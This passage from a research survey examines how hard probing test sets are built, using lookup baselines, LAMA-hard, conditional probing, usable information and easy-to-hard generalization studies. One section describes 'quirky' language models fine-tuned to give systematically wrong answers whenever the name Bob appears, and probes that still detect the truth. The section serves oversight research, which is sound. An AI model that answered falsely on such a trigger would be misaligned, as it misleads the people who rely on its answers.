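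The hard tagging sets may contain few ambiguous words. On the Penn Treebank, the exact rule covers 97.11% of the test words. If each of those words had only one tag in training and the same tag in the test data, a lookup table would score at least 97%. Zhang and Bowman's table, built from the same treebank, scored 89.9%, and a different train-test split is unlikely to explain a seven-point gap. The coverage figure would make more sense if the rule removed every word that occurs in the training data with its gold tag, even if the word also has other tags there. The filter would then have removed most of the ambiguous words along with the easy ones, leaving mainly words that are new to the probe.

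The random encoder's 25.93% on the web treebank is consistent with this, since it may be little better than always guessing a common tag such as "noun". If so, BERT's 54-point lead mostly reflects its vocabulary rather than how it handles context. Reporting results for unseen and ambiguous words separately would show whether this is true. Adding static embeddings as a third encoder would too, since they should do well on unseen words and badly on ambiguous ones.

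The exact rule has another weakness with pairs of spans, because it only matches whole pairs. *The* and *flight* count as new if they never occurred together in training, even though *the* alone is enough to predict the label "determiner". A hard set for dependency labels can therefore keep thousands of pairs whose labels can be predicted from one familiar word. A stricter filter would also remove every pair that a lookup table for either word labels correctly.

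### Facts that the training data give away

A simple predictor can be a fitted model as well as a table of memorised answers. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) used three fitted models to sort the 34,039 facts of LAMA, a benchmark of general knowledge. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Dante*, *place of birth* and *Florence*, and each of the 41 relations has up to 1,000 facts.

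This work searches for prompts instead of training a classifier on activations. The researcher gives BERT a sentence with a gap, such as *Dante was born in ___*, and checks whether the word BERT ranks highest is the gold object. BERT stays frozen, as in probing, but the prompt can be tuned on other facts with the same relation. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, searches for a string of ordinary words. Zhong and colleagues' OptiPrompt replaces the words with a few vectors and adjusts those vectors by gradient descent until BERT gives the gold objects in the training data a high probability.

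Researchers had assumed that the facts used for tuning reveal nothing about the facts in the test, since Dante's birthplace is no guide to John Donne's. Zhong and colleagues showed that this is wrong. Always guessing the most common object for the relation gets 17.3% of the facts right. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words *w₁*, *w₂*, … in the subject's name, gets 24.6%. It picks the object with the highest value of

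P(object) × P(*w₁* | object) × P(*w₂* | object) × …

For the relation "manufacturer", accuracy rises from 8.9% to 62.0% because product names such as "Chevrolet Impala" contain the manufacturer's name. For "member of", it rises from 2.2% to 59.6%, apparently because organizations with "football" in their names tend to be members of FIFA.

Zhong and colleagues fitted three models to the training facts: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with all its weights reset to random values, and a BERT with only its word embeddings reset. The third model keeps BERT's trained inner layers, but those layers no longer receive the word embeddings they were trained with. LAMA-easy contains every fact that at least one of the three models predicts correctly, and LAMA-hard contains the rest. The scores are averages over the relations.

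| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA (mined and paraphrased) | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

Replacing the handwritten prompts with AutoPrompt raises the overall score by 11.1 points. The score rises by 26.7 points on the easy facts and 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of the overall gain could come from patterns in the training facts. OptiPrompt scores 7.4 points higher than AutoPrompt on the easy facts and 6.3 points higher on the hard ones. Zhong and colleagues concluded that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the training data and at drawing facts out of the language model.

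The handwritten prompts are a useful check because nobody tuned them on the training facts, and they still score 17 points higher on the easy set. Facts that a simple predictor can guess are evidently also easier for BERT, which may have stored the fact that the *BMW E9* is a BMW or may just copy the name. The filter removes facts for which a correct answer is weak evidence that BERT stores them, including some that it does store.

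Tuned prompts can also lose accuracy on the hard set by over-predicting a common answer. In the relation "continent", 72% of the facts have the answer *Antarctica*. The simple predictors get these right by guessing the most common object, so most of them presumably end up in the easy set. A prompt tuned towards *Antarctica* therefore does better on the easy facts but worse on the hard ones. Both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. AutoPrompt's 2.4 points may therefore be a larger improvement minus the losses from this new bias.

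Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a better model may still be able to predict the hard facts from the training data. The same limitation applies to every filter of this kind, because an example is only known to be hard for the predictors that somebody has tried.

### Measuring what remains in bits

A yes-or-no filter does not record how hard each example is, so a word with two equally common tags can land in the same hard set as a word that has its gold tag once in a thousand occurrences. It also removes the easy examples. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) keeps every example and measures how much the representation adds to what a baseline already provides.

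The usual comparison trains one probe on the representation *R* and another on the baseline *B*, for example the static embedding, and subtracts:

performance(*R*) − performance(*B*)

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. Here [*B*; *R*] means the two vectors placed end to end, and the zeros fill the place of the missing representation:

performance([*B*; *R*]) − performance([*B*; 0])

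The difference matters when *B* and *R* hold different parts of the answer. Suppose half of the words in a corpus are nouns and half are verbs. The word alone determines the tag in 90% of cases, and in the other 10% both tags are equally likely. Suppose also that *R* records the tag for exactly those ambiguous words and nothing about the others. Without any input, the uncertainty about the tag is 1 bit. Knowing the word reduces it to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits, a gain of 0.9, while knowing the representation reduces it to 0.9 bits, a gain of 0.1. The usual comparison gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits, which makes *R* look far worse than a static embedding. Together, the word and the representation leave no uncertainty, so conditional probing gives 0.1 − 0 = +0.1 bits, which is all the uncertainty that remained after knowing the word.

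"Uncertainty" here has a specific definition. Let *V* be the family of probes under consideration, such as all linear ones. The entropy relative to *V* is the lowest average penalty that any probe in the family can reach:

H_V(*Y* | *R*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*(*y* | *r*)

Conditional information is then

I_V(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

The restriction to a family of probes is essential. An encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the original, but no linear probe can use it. By this measure, a language model can make information that was already in the text usable. In theory the conditional value can't fall below zero, because a probe can give *R* zero weight if *R* doesn't help.

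Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the lead of ELMo's first layer in part-of-speech tagging reflected vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues revisited the question with linear probes. In the usual comparison with static embeddings, the first layer supplied 0.20 bits about the coarse part-of-speech tag and the second supplied 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the difference. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seems to fade in the later layers, but the part missing from the static embeddings persists much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

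The effects are small, which leaves little room for estimation error. In theory, the conditional value is never lower than the usual one, because adding *B* to a probe's input cannot make it perform worse. But for sentiment, ELMo's first layer scores 0.17 bits on the conditional measure and 0.18 on the usual one. We should therefore expect errors of about 0.01 bits in these estimates, and the remaining difference of 0.02 bits between the two ELMo layers in tagging is not much larger.

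### A score for each example

These quantities are averages over a dataset. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for single examples, pointwise usable information. It needs two fitted models. The model *g* receives an empty input and so can only learn how common each label is, while *g′* receives the real input *x*. For an example with gold label *y*,

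PVI(*x* → *y*) = −log₂ *g*(*y* | nothing) + log₂ *g′*(*y* | *x*)

A high value means the input makes the gold label much more probable, so the example is easy for that family of models. If the value is negative, the input makes the gold label less probable.

In this calculation on *They book the early flight*, the input is the word together with its representation. The probabilities below are invented, and the number in brackets after each is its −log₂, in bits.

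| Word and gold tag | From tag frequencies | From the word alone | From word and representation | Gain over tag frequencies | Gain over the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *flight*, noun | 1/4 (2) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.97 (0.04) | +1.96 | 0 |
| *book*, verb | 1/8 (3) | 1/4 (2) | 1/2 (1) | +2 | +1 |
| *early*, adjective | 1/16 (4) | 1/2 (1) | 1/8 (3) | +1 | −2 |

The gain over tag frequencies is the pointwise usable information. The last column uses the word as the baseline instead of the empty input, and its average over a dataset is the conditional information. *Flight* and *book* look equally easy when compared with tag frequencies, but the representation adds nothing to the word for *flight* and 1 bit for *book*. For *early*, which can also be an adverb, the gain is positive over tag frequencies but negative over the word. The representation pushes the probe towards the wrong tag, but the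 word is informative enough that the two together still beat a guess from tag frequencies.

The gain is a poor hardness score, though. It is zero for *flight*, because the word left almost nothing to explain, and it would also be zero for a word that defeats the probe with and without the representation. The natural extension of the yes-or-no filter is the uncertainty that the baseline leaves:

*m(e)* = −log₂ *g*(*y* | *b*)

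where *b* is the baseline's input for that example. In the table this is 0.04 bits for *flight*, 1 for *early* and 2 for *book*. A researcher can select the hard set by this number and report the average gain on it. Because the score never uses the representation, a probe's own failures don't determine which examples it has to face.

Pointwise usable information doesn't have this advantage. The first term of the formula is the same for every example with the same gold label, so within a label the score ranks examples exactly by the model's loss. The score is the loss corrected for how common the label is, so it has the same circularity that Kunz and Kuhlmann saw in their own loss-based split.

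Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned whole models instead of training probes on frozen ones, although the definition allows either. On a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, BERT's hardest test example was *Wash you!*, labeled ungrammatical, with a score of −4.616 bits. If about 30% of the benchmark's sentences are ungrammatical, the first term is 1.74 bits, so BERT gave the gold label a probability of roughly 1%. A correct prediction can also have a negative score. If 70% of the examples have the gold label and the model gives that label a probability of 60%, the prediction is correct but the score is −0.22 bits.

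In the three datasets compared, errors begin at about the same score, 0.5 bits. The ranking of examples is less stable across models. Scores from different models correlate at more than 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammaticality benchmark. A hard set chosen with one model may therefore not be hard for another. Some of the lowest-scoring examples are also mislabeled.

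Newer work adapts the measure to models that take a lot of compute to fine-tune. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) extends it to prompted models. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) computes a similar quantity at each layer of a language model, using the model's own output layer in place of a trained probe. This quantity is the average penalty for an answer when the model isn't given the question, minus the average penalty when it is. The baseline is the answer's fluency without the question, which is quite different from a static embedding.

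### Choosing the baseline

The same dataset can count as hard or easy depending on the baseline. In SNLI, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. If the three labels are about equally common, the figures from Ethayarajh and colleagues imply that the full input gives BERT 1.19 bits of information about the label. The hypothesis alone gives 0.57 bits, even though nobody can judge whether it follows without reading the premise. All the words in random order give 1.11 bits.

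With the hypothesis as the baseline, about half of the usable information remains to be explained, and a good score on the remainder suggests that the model compares the two sentences. With the shuffled words as the baseline, only about 0.07 bits remain, so few examples would count as hard, and those would test whether the model uses word order. The choice of baseline therefore depends on which ability is being tested. *Investigating UD Treebanks via Dataset Difficulty Measures* (2023) found the same problem in several Universal Dependencies treebanks, where parsers score highly although the usable information barely exceeds what simple heuristics achieve.

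Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies this thinking to well-known probes of language models. The baseline's score becomes a floor, and the best score possible from the full input becomes a ceiling. A probe's result is the share of the distance between them that it covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One example is a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs. A predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips gets 80% of the squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty gets 74%, which would ordinarily count as high but is below the simpler predictor's accuracy, so its score is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. When the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, the simpler predictor gets 81% and a linear probe gets 99%. The squares with flipped discs are in effect the hard set, and only the second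 probe classifies them well.

The baseline matters just as much for place names. Counts of short letter sequences in a name predict the coordinates of places around the world with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.61. On the world and US datasets, the published probes on Llama 2 close 63 to 77% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect *R*² of 1. For places in New York City, the baseline is 0.33, and the published scores are 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Those two scores provide no evidence of a map of the city beyond what borough names and street numbers reveal.

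The ceiling matters when a researcher compares gains on two datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a task for which the best possible score is known. The gain from conditional probing was 0.58 on one dataset and 0.31 on another, but the most that any linear probe could have gained also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The share recovered was about 95% in both cases, so the smaller gain did not show a failure of the representation, as it might have seemed to without the ceiling. A small gain on a hard set can likewise mean that the input contains little more to find. Nobody can compute the ceiling exactly for ordinary text, and Garg set it to 1 for most of the published language-model probes, which can make a representation look worse than it is.

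## Easy and hard questions in tests of a model's knowledge

A probe can also test whether a model has the knowledge to judge an answer. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, and the probe predicts from the activations whether the answer is correct. Such a probe would be useful in practice if it could flag false answers that people can't check. But it has to learn from labelled examples, and people can label only the answers they can check. So it must be trained on easy questions and work on hard ones, which is the extrapolation setup. In the syntactic experiments, researchers kept hard examples out of the training data to expose shortcuts, but here they have to leave them out because they lack reliable labels.

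Researchers still need the right answers to the hard questions to score the probe, so they use questions that experts have already answered. They train the probe on the easier questions and use the labels of the harder ones only for scoring.

### Where the difficulty scores come from

Most hardness scores for questions come from human ratings, task size, or pooled model results. Human ratings reflect how difficult people find a question, for example the school grade of the exam it comes from, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, or the share of contestants who solved it. Task size measures something in the question or its solution, such as the size of the numbers in a sum or the number of reasoning steps. Pooled model results show how badly a group of language models does on the question. This is less circular than Kunz and Kuhlmann's loss measure, which used copies of the probe itself, because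 the group usually includes models other than the one under test.

LAMA-hard uses a different rule, keeping only the facts that simple predictors can't guess from the training data. Disagreement among annotators could also serve as a difficulty score, but it may only mean that the gold label is doubtful.

### Models that give wrong answers to Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) only partly uses the three sources of difficulty, and adds a fourth, how well known a place or book is. The paper tests whether a probe still detects the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions. The resulting "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake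 when it contains the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, a model accepts the result of an addition only if its first digit is one too high, so it calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, it says yes if the city is in the eastern one.

The easy and hard sets are the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. The last column of the table shows how much of a performance gap the best probing method recovered.

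| Dataset | What the model judges | Hardness score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | whether a city is the capital of its region | −log(city's population) | −103% |
| Hemisphere | whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | −log(city's population) | 92% |
| Population | whether a city has over 30,000 inhabitants | −log(city's population) | none reported |
| Authors | whether a person wrote a given book | −log(number of reader ratings) | −276% |
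| SciQ | whether an answer to a science question is right | average loss of Pythia models | 40% |
| Sentiment | whether a review is positive | average loss of Pythia models | 92% |
| Inference | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | average loss of Pythia models | 86% |
| Addition | whether a sum is right | smaller operand | 81% |
| Subtraction | whether a difference is right | smaller operand | 49% |
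| Multiplication | whether a product is right | smaller operand | 88% |
| Modular addition | whether a sum is right after division by 113, keeping the remainder | smaller operand | 73% |
| Squaring | whether a square is right | the operand | 75% |

The operands in the addition problems run from 1 to 9,999, and small numbers are much more likely than large ones. If the two operands were independent draws, the easiest quarter would contain the sums whose smaller operand is about 3 or less, and the hardest quarter would contain those in which both operands are at least 100. The draws excluded repeats, which raises both limits somewhat. Ranking sums by their smaller operand is sensible on average, because longer numbers need more steps, but it ignores carrying, so 9,998 + 3 counts as easy and 400 + 500 counts as hard.

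Mallen and colleagues checked whether their hard questions are hard for the fine-tuned models. Most of the difficulty scores modestly predict performance, but a city's population does not, so the "hard" examples in the city datasets may just be about smaller cities. They had chosen population because earlier work found that models know more about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. In the population dataset, the easiest quarter consists of large cities, all with more than 30,000 inhabitants, so every easy example has the same label and a probe trained on them cannot learn to tell the labels apart. The averages therefore cover only the other 11 datasets.

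The loss-based scores also remain partly circular. They average the losses of the Pythia models, a family of open models that range here from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and six of the eight models in the experiment are fine-tuned Pythia models.

### Separating difficulty from truthfulness

The two names and the two levels of difficulty allow several tests, three of which matter here.

| What changes | Training examples | Test examples |
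|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Alice, all questions | Bob, all questions |
| Difficulty | Alice, easy questions | Alice, hard questions |
| Both | Alice, easy questions | Bob, hard questions |

Only the second test isolates difficulty. In the last test, the labels come from questions that people could check, but the probe has to work on questions that the model gets wrong and people can't check.

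The measure throughout is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To compare datasets, Mallen and colleagues converted it into the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the correct answers, of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers from the final layer. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. The formula has the same form as Garg's, but his floor came from a simple predictor without access to the representation.

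The best of the seven methods was logistic regression on contrast pairs. The model processes each question twice, once with each of the two possible answers, and the probe receives both vectors. In the test that changes both difficulty and truthfulness, the method's average AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling, calculated before rounding. When only truthfulness changed, it recovered 89%, with an AUROC of about 0.85 and a ceiling of 0.89.

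The two ceilings show that a probe with the right training labels scores only 0.02 lower on the hardest quarter of questions than on all questions. The probe trained on easy questions is 0.08 below its ceiling and the one trained on all questions is 0.04 below, so training on easy questions seems to lower the score about as much as the change from Alice to Bob. Mallen and colleagues found only a slight loss from training on easy questions when they used Alice for both training and testing, which fits this estimate.

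The information needed to answer Bob's hard questions is also available in the final layer. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts scored about 0.86 on those questions, nearly as high as for Alice. Most of the shortfall in the 0.79 score therefore comes from what the probe learned on Alice's easy questions, although the two scores come from different layers.

The difference-in-means probe, a simpler method, subtracts the average vector of the false examples from that of the true ones. When only difficulty changed, it transferred better than the ordinary linear classifiers, although it was less accurate on examples like those in its training set. Mallen and colleagues also altered the models' activations along each probe's direction, and the difference-in-means direction affected the models' answers the most. They suggest that this closer link to the output may explain why the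 probe transfers well.

Two of the seven methods look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. This takes almost no labels, so in principle they could train on the hard questions. But they did much worse when trained on all the examples than on Alice's easy ones: one fell from 54% of the gap to 15%, and the other from 54% to 36%. Easy questions may be better training data for these methods because truth accounts for more of the variation between the vectors, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

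The choice of layer also matters, because some probes on later layers follow the model's output and so give Bob's wrong answers. A researcher without labels for the hard set can't detect this by comparing test scores. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that reaches 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. For example, if chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, they would use the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88. This rule doesn't use the hard questions, and it usually selects a middle layer.

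### Why two datasets have extreme values

A recovered gap of −276% mostly reflects a tiny denominator, which is the difference between the ceiling and the floor. In the *authors* dataset, both round to 0.64. Suppose the floor is 0.640 and the ceiling is 0.645. A probe with an AUROC of 0.667 then recovers 540% of the gap, and one with an AUROC of 0.567 recovers −1,460%. These percentages are close to the highest and one of the lowest values reported for this dataset, although the two AUROCs differ by only 0.1.

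For capitals, the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93, so −103% means an AUROC of about 0.85. Anyone who saw only an AUROC of 0.85 would probably think the probe worked well. The floor is high because the models had trouble learning Bob's mistake. Bob assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital, which is often true.

Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROC values over datasets before computing the ratio. The 75% is therefore not an average of the last column in the table of datasets, and the two extreme values barely affect it. The 40% for SciQ and the 49% for subtraction deserve more attention than those extremes because they may show actual failures to transfer.

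### School grades, reasoning steps and other ratings

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) applies seven measures of hardness to four sets of questions. ARC contains American school science questions for grades 3 to 8. The paper's questions from the MMLU benchmark cover high school and college mathematics, computing and natural science. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

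The measures of difficulty are school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering up to evaluating), question length in words, answer length in characters, the number of reasoning steps, and a score based on the loss of four smaller models. Not every dataset has every measure. For ARC, grades 3 to 5 are easy and grade 8 is hard. For GSM8K, problems with two or three steps are easy and those with six to eleven are hard. The length and loss measures use the 30th and 70th percentiles as cutoffs.

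With few exceptions, accuracy falls as a difficulty measure rises, so each measure captures some kind of difficulty. But the measures correlate fairly weakly with each other. A question from a lower grade can have a long answer or need more advanced thinking, and a hard set chosen by one measure will contain many questions that are easy by another. Hase and colleagues concluded that any claim about generalizing from easy to hard should be tested with several measures.

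They had to drop answer length as a measure of difficulty for StrategyQA. Every answer there is *yes* or *no*, so splitting by length would have put all the *no* questions in the easy set and all the *yes* questions in the hard one. The population dataset has a less extreme version of the same flaw, and counting the labels in each set would reveal it in both cases.

### Prompting with easy examples

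The main experiments used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues compared three scores on the same hard questions: after training on easy examples, after training on the same number of hard examples, and without any examples. The share of the supervision gap recovered is

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

At 100%, easy examples are as useful as hard ones. At 0%, they are no better than nothing. For prompting, where the "training" consists of placing eight or ten solved examples before the question, the results were:

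| Questions | Hardness measure | Share recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school grade | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | kind of thinking | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU | high school or college | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K | reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 |

Hase and colleagues' main finding is that easy examples recover between 70 and 100% of the gap. The evidence is strong for ARC and much weaker for the rest. The margin of error for StrategyQA includes both zero and values far above 100%. They describe the results as statistically significant, but the *p*-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079, above the usual limit of 0.05.

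A larger difference in difficulty reduces the benefit. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%. Even third-grade science helps with college questions, which suggests that the examples mainly bring out knowledge the model already has. Hase and colleagues tested whether the examples merely teach the answer format by using trivially simple questions in the same format. They rejected that explanation because accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during their original training.

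### Linear classifiers on frozen vectors

Prompting changes what the model computes, so it isn't probing. Hase and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on frozen vectors, which is. For each answer option, the model reads the question followed by that option. The vector *z* joins the last word's activations from the middle layer and the final layer, and the probe computes one number:

score = *w* · *z*

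The probe predicts the option with the highest score. It learned its weights *w* from only 160 questions, which is few for vectors with 16,384 entries, and strong regularization kept the weights from growing too large.

The share of the gap recovered varied with the training method. Hase and colleagues single out prompting and QLoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, as the methods that recover a consistently high share across the datasets. The 70 to 100% range should therefore not be read as a result about probes.

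Part of the variation may come from another small denominator. The baseline in the formula is the model's accuracy without examples, whichever method is tested. Linear classifiers trained on questions of all difficulties beat that baseline by only 3.5 points on ARC (89.5% against 85.9%), 4.7 on MMLU (53.0% against 48.3%) and 6.4 on StrategyQA (68.8% against 62.4%). If the gap on hard questions is similar, a probe that loses two points by training on easy questions loses from about a third to more than half of the recovered share.

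Measured by raw accuracy, which avoids this difficulty, linear classifiers can do better on hard questions when trained on easy ones. Hase and colleagues first assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one. On the same budget, classifiers trained on easy questions scored higher on hard questions more often than not. The researchers then assumed that labels for hard questions are wrong twice as often. On MMLU, training on easy questions worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

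This is a far better result than the one for arc length. One difference is that the easy and hard questions have the same labels in the same proportions, a correct option and several wrong ones, unlike short and long arcs. Another is that a question's difficulty may lie mostly in the work the model does before the probe reads its vectors. If the model has worked out the answer, its vectors may represent "this option is correct" in much the same way for a third-grade question and a college question.

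### Difficulty according to thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They argued that human ratings are a poor guide to which questions are hard for models, and estimated difficulty from pooled model results alone. They applied item response theory, which testing agencies use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time, with language models in place of the students.

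The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model *j* an ability θⱼ and each question *i* a difficulty βᵢ. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. For two invented models and three invented questions:

| | Easy question (β = −2) | Medium question (β = 0) | Hard question (β = 2) |
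|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model (θ = 1) | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Weaker model (θ = −1) | 73% | 27% | 5% |

Researchers don't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so they record which models answered which questions correctly and estimate the values that best explain those results. Kordi and colleagues used answers from a public leaderboard, covering between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six benchmarks. They then sorted each benchmark's questions by β and divided them into ten equal bins.

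In the best-fitting Rasch model, the probabilities of a correct answer to a question, added up across the models, equal the number of models that got it right. If all the models answered the same questions, as they apparently did within each benchmark, a question with fewer correct answers must have a higher β. The ten bins are then essentially what a researcher would get by counting how many models failed each question. The estimates of ability would matter more if different models had answered different questions.

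More elaborate versions add parameters for guessing or for how sharply a question separates strong from weak models. Kordi and colleagues rejected them after one gave middling difficulty scores to questions that no model could answer. With the simple version, a random quarter of the models ranked the questions almost the same way as the full set (a correlation of at least 0.998). This suggests that sampling error is small, but a leaderboard probably contains many variants of a few popular models, which share weaknesses. Two newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the estimates provide a better check, and they also did worse on each successively harder bin.

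The scores agree poorly with human ratings. The strongest correlations are with answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems (a rank correlation of 0.56), and with the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K (0.49). But the correlation with the number of steps in MATH is −0.08, and the correlation with answer length in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is −0.28. The hardest bin includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving, which two models with 70 billion parameters or more got wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams is in the easiest bin. Kordi and colleagues examined samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling, which could have explained cases like the rolling-ball question.

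They fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains over the original model were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin improved on the next few bins, but the benefit quickly disappeared from the middle of the scale onwards. Training on the hardest questions of BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, lowered accuracy on the easy ones.

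### Whether the two results conflict

Kordi and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Hase and colleagues, but the two sets of experiments measure different quantities. Suppose a model answers 30% of the hard questions correctly before training, 31.5% after training on easy questions and 32% after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions then recovers 75% of the supervision gap, in line with Hase and colleagues' result, but it raises accuracy by only 1.5 points, which Kordi and colleagues would count as limited transfer.

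The later study also has no equivalent of the "hard" score in that comparison. It left out tests within a bin because the model would have seen the same questions in training, so the nearest substitute is a neighbouring bin. On ARC, fine-tuning gains are close to zero for all combinations of bins, including neighbours, so the ratio would have a denominator near zero and couldn't be used to judge transfer. MMLU-Pro is better evidence of a real limit on transfer, since training on the easiest bin did help with other easy questions.

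Kordi and colleagues attribute the difference to their model-based scores, finer bins and wider choice of benchmarks. The scores can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a score based on the losses of smaller models and found that easy examples still worked well. The finer bins are a more convincing reason, because comparing the easiest tenth with the hardest tenth widens the gap in difficulty, and both studies found that a wider gap weakens transfer.

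The training method matters at least as much for probing. Kordi and colleagues updated all the weights of instruction-tuned models, using as few as about 75 questions in a bin. Such training can damage a model's existing skills, which would explain scores below the starting point. Training a probe doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause this damage, though the probe may still learn a rule that fails on hard questions. Training linear probes on the ten bins, with separate test questions in each, would show how limited transfer still is when the model is frozen.

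### Probing for difficulty itself

A model's activations may also encode how difficult a question is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict a problem's difficulty score from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. They used 60 models and 500 problems per dataset. They scored the probes by the rank correlation between predicted and recorded difficulty, which is 1 when both put the problems in the same order.

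| Problems | Source of the difficulty score | Best of all models | Smallest Qwen2.5-Coder (0.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics competitions) | human contestants | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | human contestants | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | language models | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode human difficulty much better than difficulty for other models. The human ratings are easy to decode, but the comparison uses different problems for the human and model scores. GSM8K contains only school arithmetic, so its problems probably span a narrower range of difficulty than competition problems do, and a narrower range lowers the correlation even if the probe's errors are no larger. A fair test would need both kinds of score for the same problems.

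A simple predictor would help here as well. On the competition problems, a model with half a billion parameters comes within 0.05 of the best one, although it probably can't solve many of them. The wording may reveal much of the difficulty, for instance through the problem's length or topic. For GSM8K, Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of reasoning steps and their own model-based scores. The best probe's 0.58 is not far above that, although the two studies computed their scores separately. On Codeforces, however, the correlation rises clearly with model size, which is hard to explain by simple cues that a small model would represent just as well.

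Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether the difficulty signal affects what a model does by shifting the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model along the probe's direction. Moving them towards "easy" raised accuracy on 500 problems and shortened the answers, while moving them towards "hard" mostly did the opposite. In one example, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, but it solved the problem correctly when shifted towards "easy". Part of the benefit may therefore come from preventing such breakdowns, which has little to do with judging difficulty.

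They also probed the same model during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those for model-based difficulty lost up to half of their accuracy in the early and middle layers. After adjusting for the general trend over time, the model solved more problems at checkpoints where human difficulty could be decoded better, and slightly fewer where model-based difficulty could be decoded better. These results come from a single training run, and the comparison again uses two different sets of problems. A plausible reason for the decline is that the GSM8K scores reflect which problems were hard for an older group of models, which is less relevant for a model that has since improved. Kordi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that difficulty scores from pooled results may shift as models become more capable, so a hard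 set built this way may need new scores for each generation of models.

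## Hard examples caused by the labels

Kordi and colleagues checked a sample of their hardest questions for wrong gold labels, because a wrong label can make an easy question look hard. Wrong labels affect probing in the same way. If a treebank tags *book* as a noun in *They book the early flight*, a probe that correctly predicts "verb" is marked wrong, and a better probe is more likely to make that prediction. Many hardness scores depend on the gold label, so they tend to select examples whose label is doubtful.

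### Errors, conventions and disagreements

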